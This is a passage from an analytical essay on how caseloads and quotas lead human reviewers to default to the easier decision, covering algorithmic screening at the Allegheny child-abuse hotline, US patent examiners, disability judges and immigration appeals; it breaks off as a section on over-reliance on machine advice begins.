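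In immigration enforcement, there is a further argument for requiring officials to give a reason when they reject a recommendation to pursue someone. A person whom the Home Office wrongly pursues has a motive to contest the action, but nobody complains when an official wrongly leaves someone alone. Unless the office requires a reason, that mistake or favour may leave no trace.

This argument depends on people being able to challenge a recommendation that an official wrongly accepted. Privacy International says the Home Office gave people subject to IPIC no information about how it used the tool in their cases. They may still contest the enforcement action, but they can't point out that the software relied on an outdated record if they don't know software was involved. They also can't show that an official accepted the recommendation without reading it when the official had no duty to write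 anything down.

Asking for reasons only when reviewers override a recommendation also leaves the employer with an incomplete record. The explanations show that someone examined the rejected recommendations, which is where the employer is least likely to need evidence of review. For the accepted ones, which may be the great majority, it has only a click and a timestamp. On the view the ICO took in 2019, that may not be enough to keep routine acceptances from counting as solely automated decisions.

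Requiring officials to explain their overrides restrains arbitrary decisions only if it deters bad overrides more than good ones, and a long form doesn't guarantee that. A careless official can type "not appropriate in this case" in a few seconds, while a careful one who cites the documents and answers the software's reasoning may need ten minutes. Under a quota, the form therefore puts a greater burden on the careful official. It can filter out arbitrary overrides only if someone reads the explanations and sends back the empty ones, which also takes time.

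An employer can get much of the benefit from a much shorter form. In the model, cutting the time an override takes from 600 seconds to 40, enough to write a sentence on what was wrong, raises the share of cases that reviewers inspect from 61% to 89%. Removing the requirement adds only about two more percentage points. The arguments for keeping a record therefore support a brief note far better than a long form with attachments and a supervisor's signature, unless an override could do serious and irreversible harm. Requiring a note for both choices would remove the bias towards confirming, but it would mean more writing on every case.

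The Home Office could test this on IPIC by dropping the requirement to explain rejections for a random half of recommendations, then having experienced caseworkers re-examine a sample from each half without seeing the first decision. If the requirement prevents arbitrary rejections, officials should reject more recommendations that the experienced caseworkers would accept when they don't have to explain themselves. If it mainly deters justified rejections, officials should accept more recommendations that the experienced caseworkers would reject when an explanation is required. Both effects could appear together, and the Home Office would then have to weigh one kind of error against the other. Unless it has run a comparison that it hasn't published, it doesn't know how many errors of either kind the requirement causes or prevents.

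## Street-level bureaucracy: how workers cope with too many cases

Public employees were taking shortcuts with heavy caseloads long before software made recommendations to them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980; expanded edition 2010), the political scientist Michael Lipsky developed a theory of these shortcuts from the work of teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and lawyers for the poor. He called these workers *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have discretion over their cases.

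In Lipsky's account, street-level workers always have too few resources for the job, their agencies' goals are vague or conflicting, and their performance is hard to measure. Most of their clients cannot go elsewhere. He cites an observer of one criminal court who found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. He also describes legal-aid lawyers who had a professional duty to pursue every client's case fully but would have had no time for new clients if they had.

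Extra resources may not end the shortage, because demand tends to grow with supply. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until the traffic was as slow as before. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, complaints asking for city services rose by a third. If he is right, hiring more reviewers will shorten a backlog by less than the number of extra cases they can handle, at least for services that people seek out. In work that people don't request, such as reviewing flagged posts or investigating families, the caseload depends partly on how readily the software flags a case, which managers can change.

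### Four ways of coping

Lipsky thought most of these workers were doing what they believed was their best in a job nobody could do properly. They coped partly by rationing their services. A New York welfare office closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more applicants than its staff could process that day. Boston's housing inspectors rationed less openly. They had to make several attempts to reach anyone who complained, but they could telephone when the person was likely to be out, or turn up late. After three visits with nobody home, they could drop the case.

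Workers also develop routines, in which they apply one rule to a whole category of people instead of judging each person individually. For example, a police officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so he arrests both people.

A third way workers cope is by favouring easy cases. Lipsky mentions employment counsellors who recommended only their best candidates, to keep their credibility with employers. Performance measures can reward this. In *The effect of coping on job performance*, Tummers (2015) found that frontline workers who prioritised motivated clients tended to perform better at their jobs, although the link was weaker for experienced workers.

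Finally, workers lower their aims. A teacher with too many pupils may decide that the children are dull and stop trying to teach them to read. Lipsky points out that her decision is not evidence of what the children could learn. He adds that workers tend to dismiss information that contradicts such beliefs, because their routines depend on those beliefs. This may be how a reviewer who confirms files for lack of time comes to trust the software.

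Lipsky's best-known claim is that these routines "effectively become the public policies" that workers carry out. During the Vietnam era, local draft boards worked under general national regulations, but their routines tended to favour men from affluent families over men from working-class ones. By the same reasoning, if an agency's written policy is that a person considers every recommendation, but its reviewers confirm most of them unread, its policy in practice is to let the software decide.

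Lipsky's theory has limits that matter for human review. He expected workers to behave differently where the conditions he described were absent, for example in a legal-aid office that let its lawyers take only four or five cases at a time. The workers he described also met their clients, whereas many reviewers of automated decisions see only a file. Lipsky wrote that each client hopes to be the one for whom the worker makes an exception. When the client isn't present, nobody asks the reviewer for one, which probably makes default approval easier.

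### Where default approval fits

*Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviews 35 years of research that followed Lipsky and sorts nine ways of coping into three families. The table's last column applies each family to the invented benefits officer.

| Family | Ways of coping | What the officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving towards clients | Bending or breaking rules, looking for lasting solutions, putting some clients first, using one's own time or money | Stay late to read an applicant's payslips |
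| Moving away from clients | Routines, rationing | Confirm every refusal that looks ordinary |
| Moving against clients | Rigid rule-following, confrontation | Tell an applicant that the computer has decided and refuse to look again |

Default approval belongs mainly in the second family, as a routine that spares the officer from dealing with the individual case. But her motive can vary. If she confirms 50 files unread to free two hours for a household about to lose its heating, she is moving towards that household while neglecting the other 50 applicants. The office's records would show the same confirmations whatever her motive.

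Tummers and colleagues found that frontline workers often try to help clients even under stress, so overload doesn't always make workers withdraw from them. Debby Day, the Cigna doctor who kept reading patients' records while her productivity score suffered, fits this pattern.

A later review of the same field, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), links most of these behaviours to workers' organisations and surroundings. It found no association between most coping behaviours and personal factors, which researchers often emphasise. This supports looking at the caseload first, but it doesn't prove that a lighter caseload would change what a reviewer does.

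### Whether software takes discretion away

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) reported that street-level bureaucrats had vanished from some large public agencies, where system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In these *system-level bureaucracies*, the people who design the system hold most of the discretion, and they exercise it before any particular citizen applies.

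A reviewer of automated decisions works somewhere between these two kinds of agency. Designers have decided what the software will recommend, but she can still override the recommendation.

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, divides research on technology and frontline work into two positions: the *curtailment thesis*, that technology reduces or removes workers' discretion, and the *enablement thesis*, that it gives them new resources to act with. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles and suggest that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones.

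A randomised trial in child protection supports the enablement thesis. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that hospitalisations of children for injuries fell by 21% when workers had an algorithm's support, and suggests that the tool helped workers take in information about families that they would otherwise have missed. This result concerns children's overall safety, which a tool can improve on average even if its users still miss many of its mistakes.

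Both theses can be true of the same office. Software that collects a family's records on one screen saves a caseworker an hour of searching. If it also fills in a decision, and she has to complete a long form to change it, acting on her own judgment takes more work. A quota can then take away the hour she saved, although officially she has as much discretion as before.

### The prediction

Lipsky's theory implies that overloaded reviewers will tend to adopt a machine's recommendations. They need a routine that simplifies complicated cases, but inventing one takes effort and is risky, since a homemade rule such as "refuse anyone with missing payslips" may break the law or offend a supervisor. The software recommends a decision for every case without any effort from the reviewer, and the employer has already approved its use. Accepting the recommendation is therefore a ready-made routine, and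 workers are likely to rely on it more as their caseloads grow.

The prediction should hold less well for experienced workers, whose own routines may be just as quick. It also assumes that confirming is the choice that relieves the pressure, which was not always true in a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania.

### Wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener recommends whether to investigate a report ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"), and a supervisor makes the final decision. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which uses public records to estimate how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again, and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the report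 a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

A malfunction caused some of the database queries behind the score to wrongly return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and decided. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

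Staff responded to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. They screened in 66% of the reports that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the malfunction.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that staff had chosen well. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a clear difference only in the top range. Human review therefore did less to protect families the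 software wrongly marked as dangerous than children whose danger it had underestimated.

This is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine. But even with the correction, more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels ended in an investigation. What the caller had said surely justified some of those investigations, so the figure isn't an error rate. The results also don't show that anyone noticed the malfunction. The screeners could see the records that the software should have used to calculate the score. A screener who read them and gave the score little weight would have made the same corrections without knowing that the score was wrong.

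De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had access to those records, time to inspect them and earlier training in deciding without a score. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, and they did not compare busy periods with quiet ones. Their study therefore shows that people with records, training and some time can resist wrong recommendations, but not whether they would still do so with half the time. The county could check its own files to see whether screeners followed wrong scores more often on days with many calls.

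### Pressure not to override too often

A few years later, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same office for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that workers made the corrections by relying on details the score left out. Workers knew, for instance, that a father with a criminal record was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that a long series of reports came from two parents in a custody dispute.

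The researchers also found that some workers accepted the score against their own judgment. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody the researchers spoke to knew of an official limit on overrides, but several believed they had overridden too often in some months. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Managers of Polish employment advisers put similar pressure on their staff.

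Staff also had to write down their reasons for overriding a mandatory label. The tool's designers wanted this step to slow people down and make them reflect. Workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some had received replies that merely explained why the score was right. The workers believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it.

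The county's account is more favourable. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by its Department of Human Services, says the application preselects a decision for high-risk and some low-risk reports. It says supervisors can change the selection "and do so regularly", but gives no rate in that passage. Another department summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, describes screeners as using the algorithm cautiously, to supplement their professional judgment.

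These accounts can both be true. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed decisions from the tool's first 17 months, when many screeners had learned the job without it, while Kawakami and colleagues heard from workers after about five years. Staff could also have overridden many labels, as the county says, while confirming others they thought were wrong. Thirteen interviews show that some workers felt this pressure, but not how many decisions it changed.

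The pressure workers described came from the monitoring of overrides, not from a quota. The only indication of their pace comes from an hour and a half of observation, in which two supervisors made 14 decisions, or about one every six and a half minutes, while explaining their thinking to a researcher. Allegheny therefore shows that an organisation can push people towards default approval without setting a speed target.

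### Which shortcut workers take

Heavy caseloads sometimes led Allegheny's staff to depart from the software's recommendation. A caseworker had to investigate every report that staff screened in. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff followed only the tool. A supervisor screened out a report with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of reports screened in stayed at about 45% after the county adopted the tool, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could.

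A shortage of investigators can even force staff to override the software. Suppose an office receives 100 reports a day, can investigate 45, and has software that recommends investigating 60. Staff must override at least 15 recommendations a day, whether or not they read the files. An auditor who saw that staff rejected a quarter of the recommendations might conclude that they reviewed the files carefully, but they could have chosen which ones to reject by the length of the report.

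Workers under pressure may even slow down. At a social services centre in Roxbury, Boston, overloaded staff made their interviews longer to put off the next client. Lipsky's theory covers this behaviour as easily as it covers rushing. Its main weakness as a source of predictions is that it explains why workers take shortcuts but not which ones they will take.

How workers respond to time pressure depends largely on whose time is short. In the benefits office, the officer is short of time, and confirming the automated decision saves it. In Allegheny, investigators were also scarce, and a supervisor could save their time by screening a report out. Habit matters too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up study of the same hotline, found that senior screeners persistently screened in more reports than their junior colleagues, although both groups used the same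 tool.

Fieldwork is well suited to separating these influences. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that most experiments on people and algorithms leave out the time limits, scarce resources and organisational pressures that shape decisions in real agencies, and calls for ethnographic research instead. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) is a later ethnographic study. To distinguish lack of time from pressure to agree, an observer would need to record how long each worker spent on a case, which documents they opened, and which decision they thought was right before they submitted one.

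## Quotas without a machine: patent examiners and administrative judges

An Allegheny call screener who accepted a score may have trusted it, run short of time, or worried about the monthly meeting on overrides. Trust in the machine can't explain decisions in offices where no software recommends them. US patent examiners and Social Security disability judges worked to production targets for years without such software, and in both jobs one decision requires more justification than the other. If they favor the easier decision when time is short, the cause must be the time pressure and the paperwork.

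Patent examiners and administrative judges have no machine output to approve by default, but each office has a default outcome, which follows when the official doesn't find the time to justify a different one.

### Why a hurried patent examiner grants

The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same technology, and a supervisor assigns it to one of them roughly at random. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as *prior art*. She then decides, among other things, whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field.

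US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements. An examiner who wants to refuse it has to find a reason and explain it in writing, and if she can't do so in the time she has, she is supposed to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, point out that a grant requires essentially no justification. Even a vague, badly argued rejection takes longer to write, and the application tends to come back with a reply from the applicant's lawyer, which takes more of the examiner's time.

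Rejecting an invention as obvious usually takes more work than rejecting it as not new. One earlier document that covers the invention is enough to show that it isn't new, but to show that it is obvious, the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

The examiner has an average of about 19 hours for all of this, spread over several years of correspondence. A quota sets those hours. Examiners earn credits for the first decision on an application and for its final disposal, up to two per application, and the office strongly encourages them to meet their credit target every two weeks. Like the benefits officer, they can spend more time on one case if they save it on another. "I'm essentially fighting for my life," a junior examiner said of the effect in a report that the office commissioned in 2010.

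The hours a patent examiner gets for each application depend on the technology and on her grade in the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10 to 15%, on the theory that senior examiners work faster. At GS-14 she has about half the time she had at GS-7 for the same kind of application.

### What happened when examiners lost time

Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to measure how time affects examiners' decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. They also obtained staff lists through freedom of information requests to learn the grade of each of about 9,000 examiners. Their main estimates use nearly 1.16 million of the applications. Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the period.

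Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more generous from the start. The study instead compares each examiner with herself at different grades. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

chance of a grant = examiner's own baseline + effect of the year + effect of her grade

The baseline, which economists call an *examiner fixed effect*, accounts for anything constant about an examiner, such as a lenient temperament, so the analysis measures how her decisions change when her grade changes. A second version also controls for years of experience, since those in higher grades have usually been examiners longer.

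| Grade | Hours for a simple field (compound tools) | Hours for a complex field (artificial intelligence) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, holding experience constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with authority to sign first decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
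| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

An examiner's grant rate rises with each promotion. At GS-14 it is 18.6 percentage points higher than it was at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher with experience held constant. The lower figure is safer because grant rates also rise by about seven points in an examiner's first few years, when promotions are often made, and the higher figure doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

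Within a grade, the pattern reverses. An examiner's grant rate jumps when she reaches GS-14, then declines, and after about nine years it is more than five points below its level just after the promotion. Examiners seem to get better at writing rejections with experience, but lose some of the time they need to write them when they are promoted. If they simply grew lenient or lazy with age, the rate would keep climbing after the promotion.

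The kind of work examiners cut is also consistent with time pressure. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness, which take the most time, fell by 5 percentage points from an average of about 45%, while the other grounds levelled out. Examiners also seem to have searched less. Of the earlier documents listed on a granted patent, the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5.1 points, or by 2 points with experience held constant. This measure covers only granted patents, so part of the fall could come from a change in which applications the office granted.

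The additional grants may not have been mistakes, since examiners with more time might have been refusing good inventions. To check, Frakes and Wasserman examined about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44% of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

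A fall in the average success rate implies that the additional patents were considerably worse than average. Suppose an examiner grants 100 patents and 50 of them also succeed abroad. With less time, she grants those 100 and 20 more, and the success rate falls to 45%, or 54 out of 120. Only four of the additional 20 therefore succeed abroad, a rate of 20%. The foreign offices make mistakes too, so an invention they refuse isn't necessarily one the US should have refused. The comparison shows that the additional patents were more doubtful than the rest, but it doesn't show how many were invalid.

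Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had a GS-7 examiner's hours. That is a large effect for an office that handles hundreds of thousands of applications annually, though it doesn't show whether the extra time would be worth its cost.

### Whether lighter supervision explains the rise

Promotion changes how much of an examiner's work is reviewed, as well as how much time she gets. A colleague with full signing authority must review the decisions of examiners up to GS-13, except that those with partial authority can sign first decisions alone. At GS-14, examiners can sign all their decisions alone. Perhaps promoted examiners grant more because fewer of their decisions are checked.

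The lower promotions help separate the effect of less time from the effect of less supervision, because they reduce an examiner's allotted hours without formally changing who reviews her work. Most of the rise in her grant rate comes before that formal change. By GS-13, when she still has no authority to sign, the rate has risen by 14.8 of the eventual 18.6 points, or by 6.6 of 10.3 with experience held constant.

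The lowest grades are also weak evidence because examiners usually leave them within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 probably gives the clearest evidence, since many examiners spend several years at GS-12 and the formal review stays the same. Their allotted hours fall by about 13% and their grant rate rises by 3.3 percentage points, or by 1.7 holding experience constant. To earn this promotion, they must also complete legal training and pass written tests, which should, if anything, make them better at rejecting bad applications.

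Supervisors may still informally relax their oversight as an examiner is promoted, and Frakes and Wasserman concede that they can't rule this out. They reply that an examiner who was shirking would have no special reason to drop obviousness rejections. They add that, to produce the decline within grades, supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then gradually tighten up. The second reply seems stronger, because a shirker might well drop the hardest task first, but it is difficult to see why supervision would follow that pattern.

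They tested several other explanations. Higher pay doesn't explain the result, because examiners also get substantial raises within a grade, with no change in their allotted hours, and their grant rates don't rise with those raises. The office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for granting more readily, since those promoted fastest had lower grant rates than those promoted slowly. Incoming applications hardly differed by grade on the two characteristics that could be checked, the applicant's size and whether it had already filed abroad.

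The study measures the hours the office allots, not the hours examiners work. Some examiners presumably work unpaid evenings to protect their standards. If so, actually losing time would have a larger effect than these estimates show.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

A direct test would change the hours allowed per application without changing the examiner's grade. The Patent Office came close in February 2010, when it gave every examiner two more hours per application. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a working paper on medicines, used that change.

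They distinguished primary drug patents, which cover the active ingredient, from secondary patents, which cover something peripheral, such as the dose or how a patient takes the drug. Secondary patents can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for longer. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly with tools the office has long had, but judging whether a new coating or capsule is obvious takes more thought. Losing hours should therefore harm the examination of secondary patents more.

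The results fit that prediction. The researchers knew the exact date of each promotion, so they could compare patents issued just before and just after it. By their markers, secondary patents were about 10 percentage points less likely to be valid after the examiner's promotion. They found no such drop for active-ingredient patents. Their validity marker also improved when examiners got the two extra hours.

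The contrast between the two kinds of patent is the more useful finding for human review in general, because the same promotions, which also changed pay and supervision, damaged only the decisions that took long to check. If the change in supervision alone explained the damage, examiners should have become careless about active ingredients too.

In the same year as the two-hour reform, the office also changed how examiners earned credits and how managers appraised them, according to the appendix to the 2017 study. Those changes may have contributed to the improvement in 2010, but the improvement does rule out promotion as the cause.

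The drop after promotion was also temporary, and the validity of secondary patents returned to its earlier level within about a year. Examiners apparently learned to manage with fewer hours, which suggests that less time needn't permanently lower quality if workers stay long enough to adapt. But examiners might have continued to improve if their hours hadn't been cut.

### Examination time and AI search since then

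The hours allotted to examiners in these studies had stayed largely the same since 1976, apart from the 2010 increase. Since October 2019, the office has given examiners extra time for applications with many claims, a long description or many cited documents. This addresses a weakness of average time budgets, which allow the same time for applications of any length.

By contrast, from October 2025, examiners get credit for only one interview with the applicant in each round of examination. They need a supervisor's approval to get credit for more, so they have to justify the time they spend asking further questions if it is to count.

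Patent examiners also increasingly work with machine advice. They have had an AI tool for finding similar documents since 2022. In October 2025 the patent office began a pilot in which software searches the prior art before an examiner takes up the application, and sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents.

Such a list should make rejecting an application easier, because it does some of the searching that a hurried examiner skips. It can't write the argument for obviousness, which was the part that suffered most. An examiner short of time might also treat the ten documents as all there is to find, and the office could cut her hours to match the time saved. Anyone with the office's records could test the list's effect using the 2017 study's approach, by checking whether grant rates still jump on promotion among examiners who have the list.

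### Disability judges and the goal of 500 decisions

If the US Social Security Administration refuses someone disability benefits twice, that person can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency employee whose independence the law protects. In October 2007, the agency's chief judge asked each judge to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient decisions" a year to reduce the backlog. At the time, 56% of the judges were issuing fewer than 500 a year.

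A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has four hours per case with a caseload of 500, and a little under three with 700. In that time, the judge must read the medical file, hold the hearing and reach a decision.

In April 2013 the judges' union sued the Social Security Administration. Ohlemacher (2013), in *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*, reported the union's central claim that, to clear cases faster, judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied. Denials take longer because a claimant who loses can appeal to a federal court, so the judge has to write a decision that will survive the appeal. Nobody appeals an award to the courts, so the judge can analyse the case less carefully.

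The union's claim is plausible, but its own president could give no example. Randall Frye, a disability judge himself, told the Associated Press that he had never awarded benefits just to clear a case faster and couldn't name any judge who had. Courthouse News quoted the interview with some scorn. Frye's answer is weak evidence against the claim, since a judge who admitted to doing this would be confessing to a breach of duty.

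The agency denied that it had a quota. Colvin (2014), in *Testimony on Carolyn W. Colvin, Acting Commissioner*, told Congress that the agency had "never required" 500 to 700 decisions, that most judges were already reaching that range, and that it capped new cases at 840 a year per judge to protect quality. Judges were exempt from performance appraisals and couldn't earn performance awards, so they had far more formal protection than a medical director at Cigna. The union alleged that managers still enforced the goal through formal and informal discipline.

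No court tested these allegations. A district judge dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2015. In his opinion for the court in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, Judge Richard Posner (2015) treated the goal as a quota for the sake of argument and accepted much of the union's reasoning. He wrote that, beyond some point, a higher quota makes any worker spend less time on each task, and compared the judges to a man deboning chickens on a faster conveyor belt. He also mentioned evidence that the judges who decided the most cases awarded benefits in a higher share of them.

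The union lost because Posner held that the law forbidding agencies to direct a judge's decisions doesn't extend to the incidental side effects of a genuine production quota. He added that if the agency restricted hearings to 15 minutes purely for efficiency, the harm might be great enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. Kenneth Ripple, who agreed with the result, doubted that courts should have to work out whether an agency's motives were genuine. He warned that even well-meant measures can seriously undermine adjudication.

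Posner noted that the disability trust fund was close to running out, so the agency was under pressure to award less. If the quota did increase awards, its effect was the opposite of what the agency would have wanted. A sceptic can suspect that Cigna or the Home Office wanted the outcome that hurried reviewers produced, but that suspicion makes little sense at Social Security.

### Judges who awarded benefits almost every time

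*Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration*, a June 2014 report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, found that judges awarded benefits in 65.8% of cases between 2005 and 2013. Judges who approved more than 75% of their cases in a year awarded benefits to more than 1.3 million people. One judge, Charles Bridges, approved 95% of his cases, and an internal agency review of a sample found that the evidence couldn't support 60% of the decisions.

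A high award rate doesn't prove that judges were careless. Colvin explained that by the time of a hearing, a claimant is more than a year older, may be sicker, and usually has a fuller medical file than the one the agency first refused. Reviews of individual decisions are better evidence. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Social Security Administration Oversight* (2014), Tom Coburn, a senator and physician whose staff had read 300 randomly selected cases from three offices, testified that 25% should never have been approved under the agency's own rules. He said the agency itself had found a similar rate, 22%. But without a matching figure for mistaken denials, these reviews aren't enough to tell whether errors leaned towards awards.

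David Daugherty of West Virginia is the most notorious judge, but his case is the least useful as evidence about quotas because illegal payments are enough to explain his speed. He had an award rate of nearly 99%, and in a random sample of 128 of his decisions, only one involved a hearing of more than five minutes. Coburn described a scheme in which Daugherty took over the cases of one lawyer, Eric Conn, and told Conn what medical evidence each file needed. In 2017 Daugherty pleaded guilty to accepting illegal payments.

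According to Coburn, the chief judge of that office could have stopped him but chose not to, and the agency sent the chief judge around the country to teach others how to run their offices. An agency that counts decisions without reading them will have trouble telling a corrupt judge from an efficient one.

For years the agency checked denials more closely than awards. When a claimant appealed a denial, the agency's Appeals Council could send it back, and those returns served as a measure of the judge's quality. Colvin acknowledged that the agency didn't have the resources to look at awards before it created a new quality division in fiscal year 2010. Bad denials could therefore hurt a judge's record, while bad awards were unlikely to. A reviewer whose employer audits only overrides is in a similar position.

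The Associated Press reported that Gerald Krafsur, a judge who had approved more than 90% of his cases, defended his record by writing that he had heard thousands and never had one overturned because the applicant wasn't disabled. His defence is weakened by the fact that, for much of that period, almost nobody was in a position to overturn one.

From fiscal year 2011, the agency reviewed a random sample of awards before paying them. Colvin said that the number of judges with extremely high or extremely low award rates had since dropped. The goal of 500 to 700 decisions was still in place, so checking both awards and denials may have restrained the judges without giving them more time. But Congress was investigating in the same years, and judges who expected to be named in a Senate report may have denied more claims for that reason.

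Later reviews also show that judges can rely on reasoning someone else has prepared. The House Oversight Committee's *Misplaced Priorities* (2014) examined the agency's reviews of 48 selected judges and found numerous deficiencies in every judge's work. Among other failings, judges relied too heavily on medical briefs from claimants' paid representatives. Such a brief gives a judge ready-made reasons for an award, as the nurse's draft at Cigna did for a denial. The 48 judges weren't a random sample, so their failings don't indicate how common the problem was.

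The evidence on disability judges is limited compared with the patent research. Judges who decide more cases award benefits more often. Haste may lead to awards, or generous judges may finish sooner because awards take less writing. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each judge's decisions before and after October 2007. If the goal caused awards, the award rate should have risen most among judges who had been deciding fewer than 500 cases and then sped up.

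### Immigration appeals, where the short decision was a dismissal

Patent applicants and disability claimants benefit when officials choose the quickest decision, but people who appealed to the US Board of Immigration Appeals were worse off. The board, part of the Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' decisions, and most people who appeal to it are under a judge's order to leave the country.

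In 2002 the board had a backlog of about 56,000 cases. A new rule that took effect that September let one member decide most appeals instead of three, and set a 90-day deadline for those decisions. The member could uphold the immigration judge's order with an *affirmance without opinion*, which consisted of two standard sentences and could not include any reasons. The board had used these affirmances since 1999, but the new rule allowed them in many more cases. A member who thought the judge was wrong generally had to refer the case to a panel of three, unless a new law or precedent plainly required a reversal.

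One of the two outcomes took far more work, because it required two colleagues and a written opinion instead of two prewritten sentences.

In a 2003 study for the American Bar Association, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney found that the Board of Immigration Appeals had ruled for the person appealing in about one case in four before the spring of 2002 and in about one in ten afterwards. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld the board's procedure, though it noted that the member who rejected Mr Albathani's appeal had decided more than 50 cases in a single day, about one every ten minutes.

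The same reform also cut the board from 23 seats to 11, and critics observed that the members forced out were among those who had most often ruled for immigrants. A tougher board would have dismissed more appeals under any procedure. Unlike the patent study, this case doesn't rule out trust as an explanation. A board member reviews a judge's decision and may uphold it because she trusts the judge. In that respect, the board is the closest of the three to human review of software, with the immigration judge in the software's place.

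### The quick decision and the person it favours

In all three offices, when pressure to work faster was greater, officials more often made whichever decision took less justification. That decision helped inventors and disability claimants but harmed migrants, so neither generosity nor harshness under pressure explains all three results. The theory that officials serve their employer's interest is hard to reconcile with the Social Security results.

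A rival explanation that fits all three is that officials under pressure may favour whoever is in front of them, as Lipsky's account of clients hoping for an exception would suggest. Inventors' lawyers often speak to the examiner, and disability claimants appear before the judge in person, usually with nobody arguing the other side. The board's members, by contrast, mostly see only a file, and the government has its own lawyers in the case.

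The patent evidence counts against this. Inventors' lawyers can speak to an examiner about an active ingredient as easily as about a capsule, yet promotion lowered the quality only of the patents that took long to check. Examiners cut back most on the rejections that needed the most work, as we would expect if they were responding to the work involved rather than to the presence of a lawyer. The board's reform also changed the paperwork while the parties stayed the same, although the board's membership changed too.

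Reviewers therefore seem to default to whichever decision takes less work, regardless of which party it favours. The evidence for this is strong for patent examiners but only suggestive for the two sets of judges. Halving examiners' time raised the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points, so even at GS-14 they still refused many applications. Professionals with hours for each case shift towards the easier decision but still sometimes make the harder one. In the model of how many cases a reviewer can inspect, the same pressure does far more damage when reviewers have two minutes per case, but these offices provide no evidence of how people behave under that limit.

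## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on machine advice

Participants in laboratory experiments on time pressure have between two seconds and about a minute per case, while patent examiners have hours. Many participants decide with a machine's recommendation on the screen. The experimenters know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count mistakes that an office's records leave out.

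### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person who receives a machine's recommendation can decide correctly by following correct advice or by overriding wrong advice. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 100 cases. Every case has two possible outcomes, and the software is right in 80.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
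|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation, confirmed | 76 | 64 |
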